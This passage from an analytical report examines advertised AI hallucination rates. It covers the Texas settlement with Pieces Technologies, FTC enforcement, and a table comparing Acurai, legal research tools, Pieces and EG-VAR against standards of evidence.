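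The meaning of the claim depends mostly on the word "severe", which Pieces defined through its own classification of risks. A summary could contain several false statements without affecting the rate if none of them counted as severe. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* lists a second advertised figure, a "critical" rate below 0.001%. That is the same number as 1 per 100,000, so the figures don't show how the two categories differ.

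If the rate was per summary, an error-free test would have needed about 300,000 summaries to support it. At five minutes each, checking them would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one clinician. Pieces had produced over 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, more than enough for such a test, but someone would still have had to check them. In an earlier press release, Pieces Technologies gave a severe rate of less than 0.1%, a hundred times higher, and said that it guaranteed this rate by contract, though such a contract can only settle who pays for an error and doesn't prevent one.

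The settlement imposed no fine. *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), a note by the law firm Orrick, quotes its main terms. For five years, Pieces must disclose what any advertised metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor. It must also tell customers about known limits and possible harms.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on health privacy, that the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates and did not mention safety, and that the industry had no shared system for classifying such errors (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). The last point is fair, but it gives a company reason to explain its own scale to buyers rather than advertise a bare number from it. The attorney general's press release gave no corrected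 rate, so the public still doesn't know how far off the advertised one was. Smarter Technologies has since bought Pieces and built its note-writing software into a new product, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*.

US regulators still pursue exaggerated claims about AI. Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* counts more than a dozen such cases by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025, many of them over claims made to other businesses. But the law requires much less than this section does. The Texas terms cover definitions, methods and known limits, and a company could meet them while reporting a high error rate. The FTC's July 2026 policy statement on the accuracy of AI output covers companies that secretly sacrifice accuracy for some other goal, but not ordinary hallucinations,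 as Mondaq's *FTC's Proposal Warns Businesses On Accuracy Of AI Output* explains.

### EG-VAR by the same requirements

The table compares these claims with Ren's. The column for legal tools combines what the companies advertised with what Magesh and colleagues found.

| Requirement | Acurai | Legal research tools, 2024 | Pieces Technologies | EG-VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition fixed in advance | Clear in the paper, but not preregistered | No, it varied between companies and even within one | Its own severity scale | Yes for "verified"; the title's "hallucination" is broader |
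| Stated scope | In the paper, but not in the press release's headline claim | Linked citations only, for LexisNexis | Summaries of hospital records | Tables with prepared rules |
| Coverage reported with errors | Answered all 37 cases | Not in the advertisements; 38–82% complete answers in the study | Not in the advertised rates | Yes, about 112 of 120 certified |
| Mechanism and trusted parts | No, a model writes the answer unchecked | Possible for links, not for what the answer says | No, several methods that lower the rate | Yes, for unsupported verified answers |
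| Tests from question to display | Partly, with passages supplied | Yes, by outsiders, who found many errors | No public test found | Partly, with the right table supplied |
| Hard cases | No | Some, including false premises and overruled cases | No public test found | Altered tables, but not conflicting sources |
| Independent replication | None found, though the answers are public | Outsiders' results contradicted the broad claims | None found; the settlement allows for an auditor | None found |
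| Display of what is not certified | No | No, and some citations were missing | Not known | Separates verified answers from abstentions, but not misread questions |

EG-VAR has a much stronger claim of elimination than the other three, mainly because only it has a published argument for why a defined failure can't occur in the answer itself. If Ren's assumptions hold, the system has eliminated verified answers that lack recorded evidence. Ren treats whether the formal goal matches what the user asked as a separate question.

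The phrase "path toward eliminating" is less convincing for the errors that remain. Ren writes that the test with model-written goals "bounds formalizer error at 3.3%", but 3.3% is only the observed rate, 4 misreadings in 120 questions. Even if those questions are representative, the 95% upper bound is about 7.5%. To lower the rate, Ren mainly proposes training models on more questions paired with correct formal goals. That would probably work, and newer models already translate more accurately, but like the progress developers have made on hallucination in general, it would make misreadings rarer without making them impossible.
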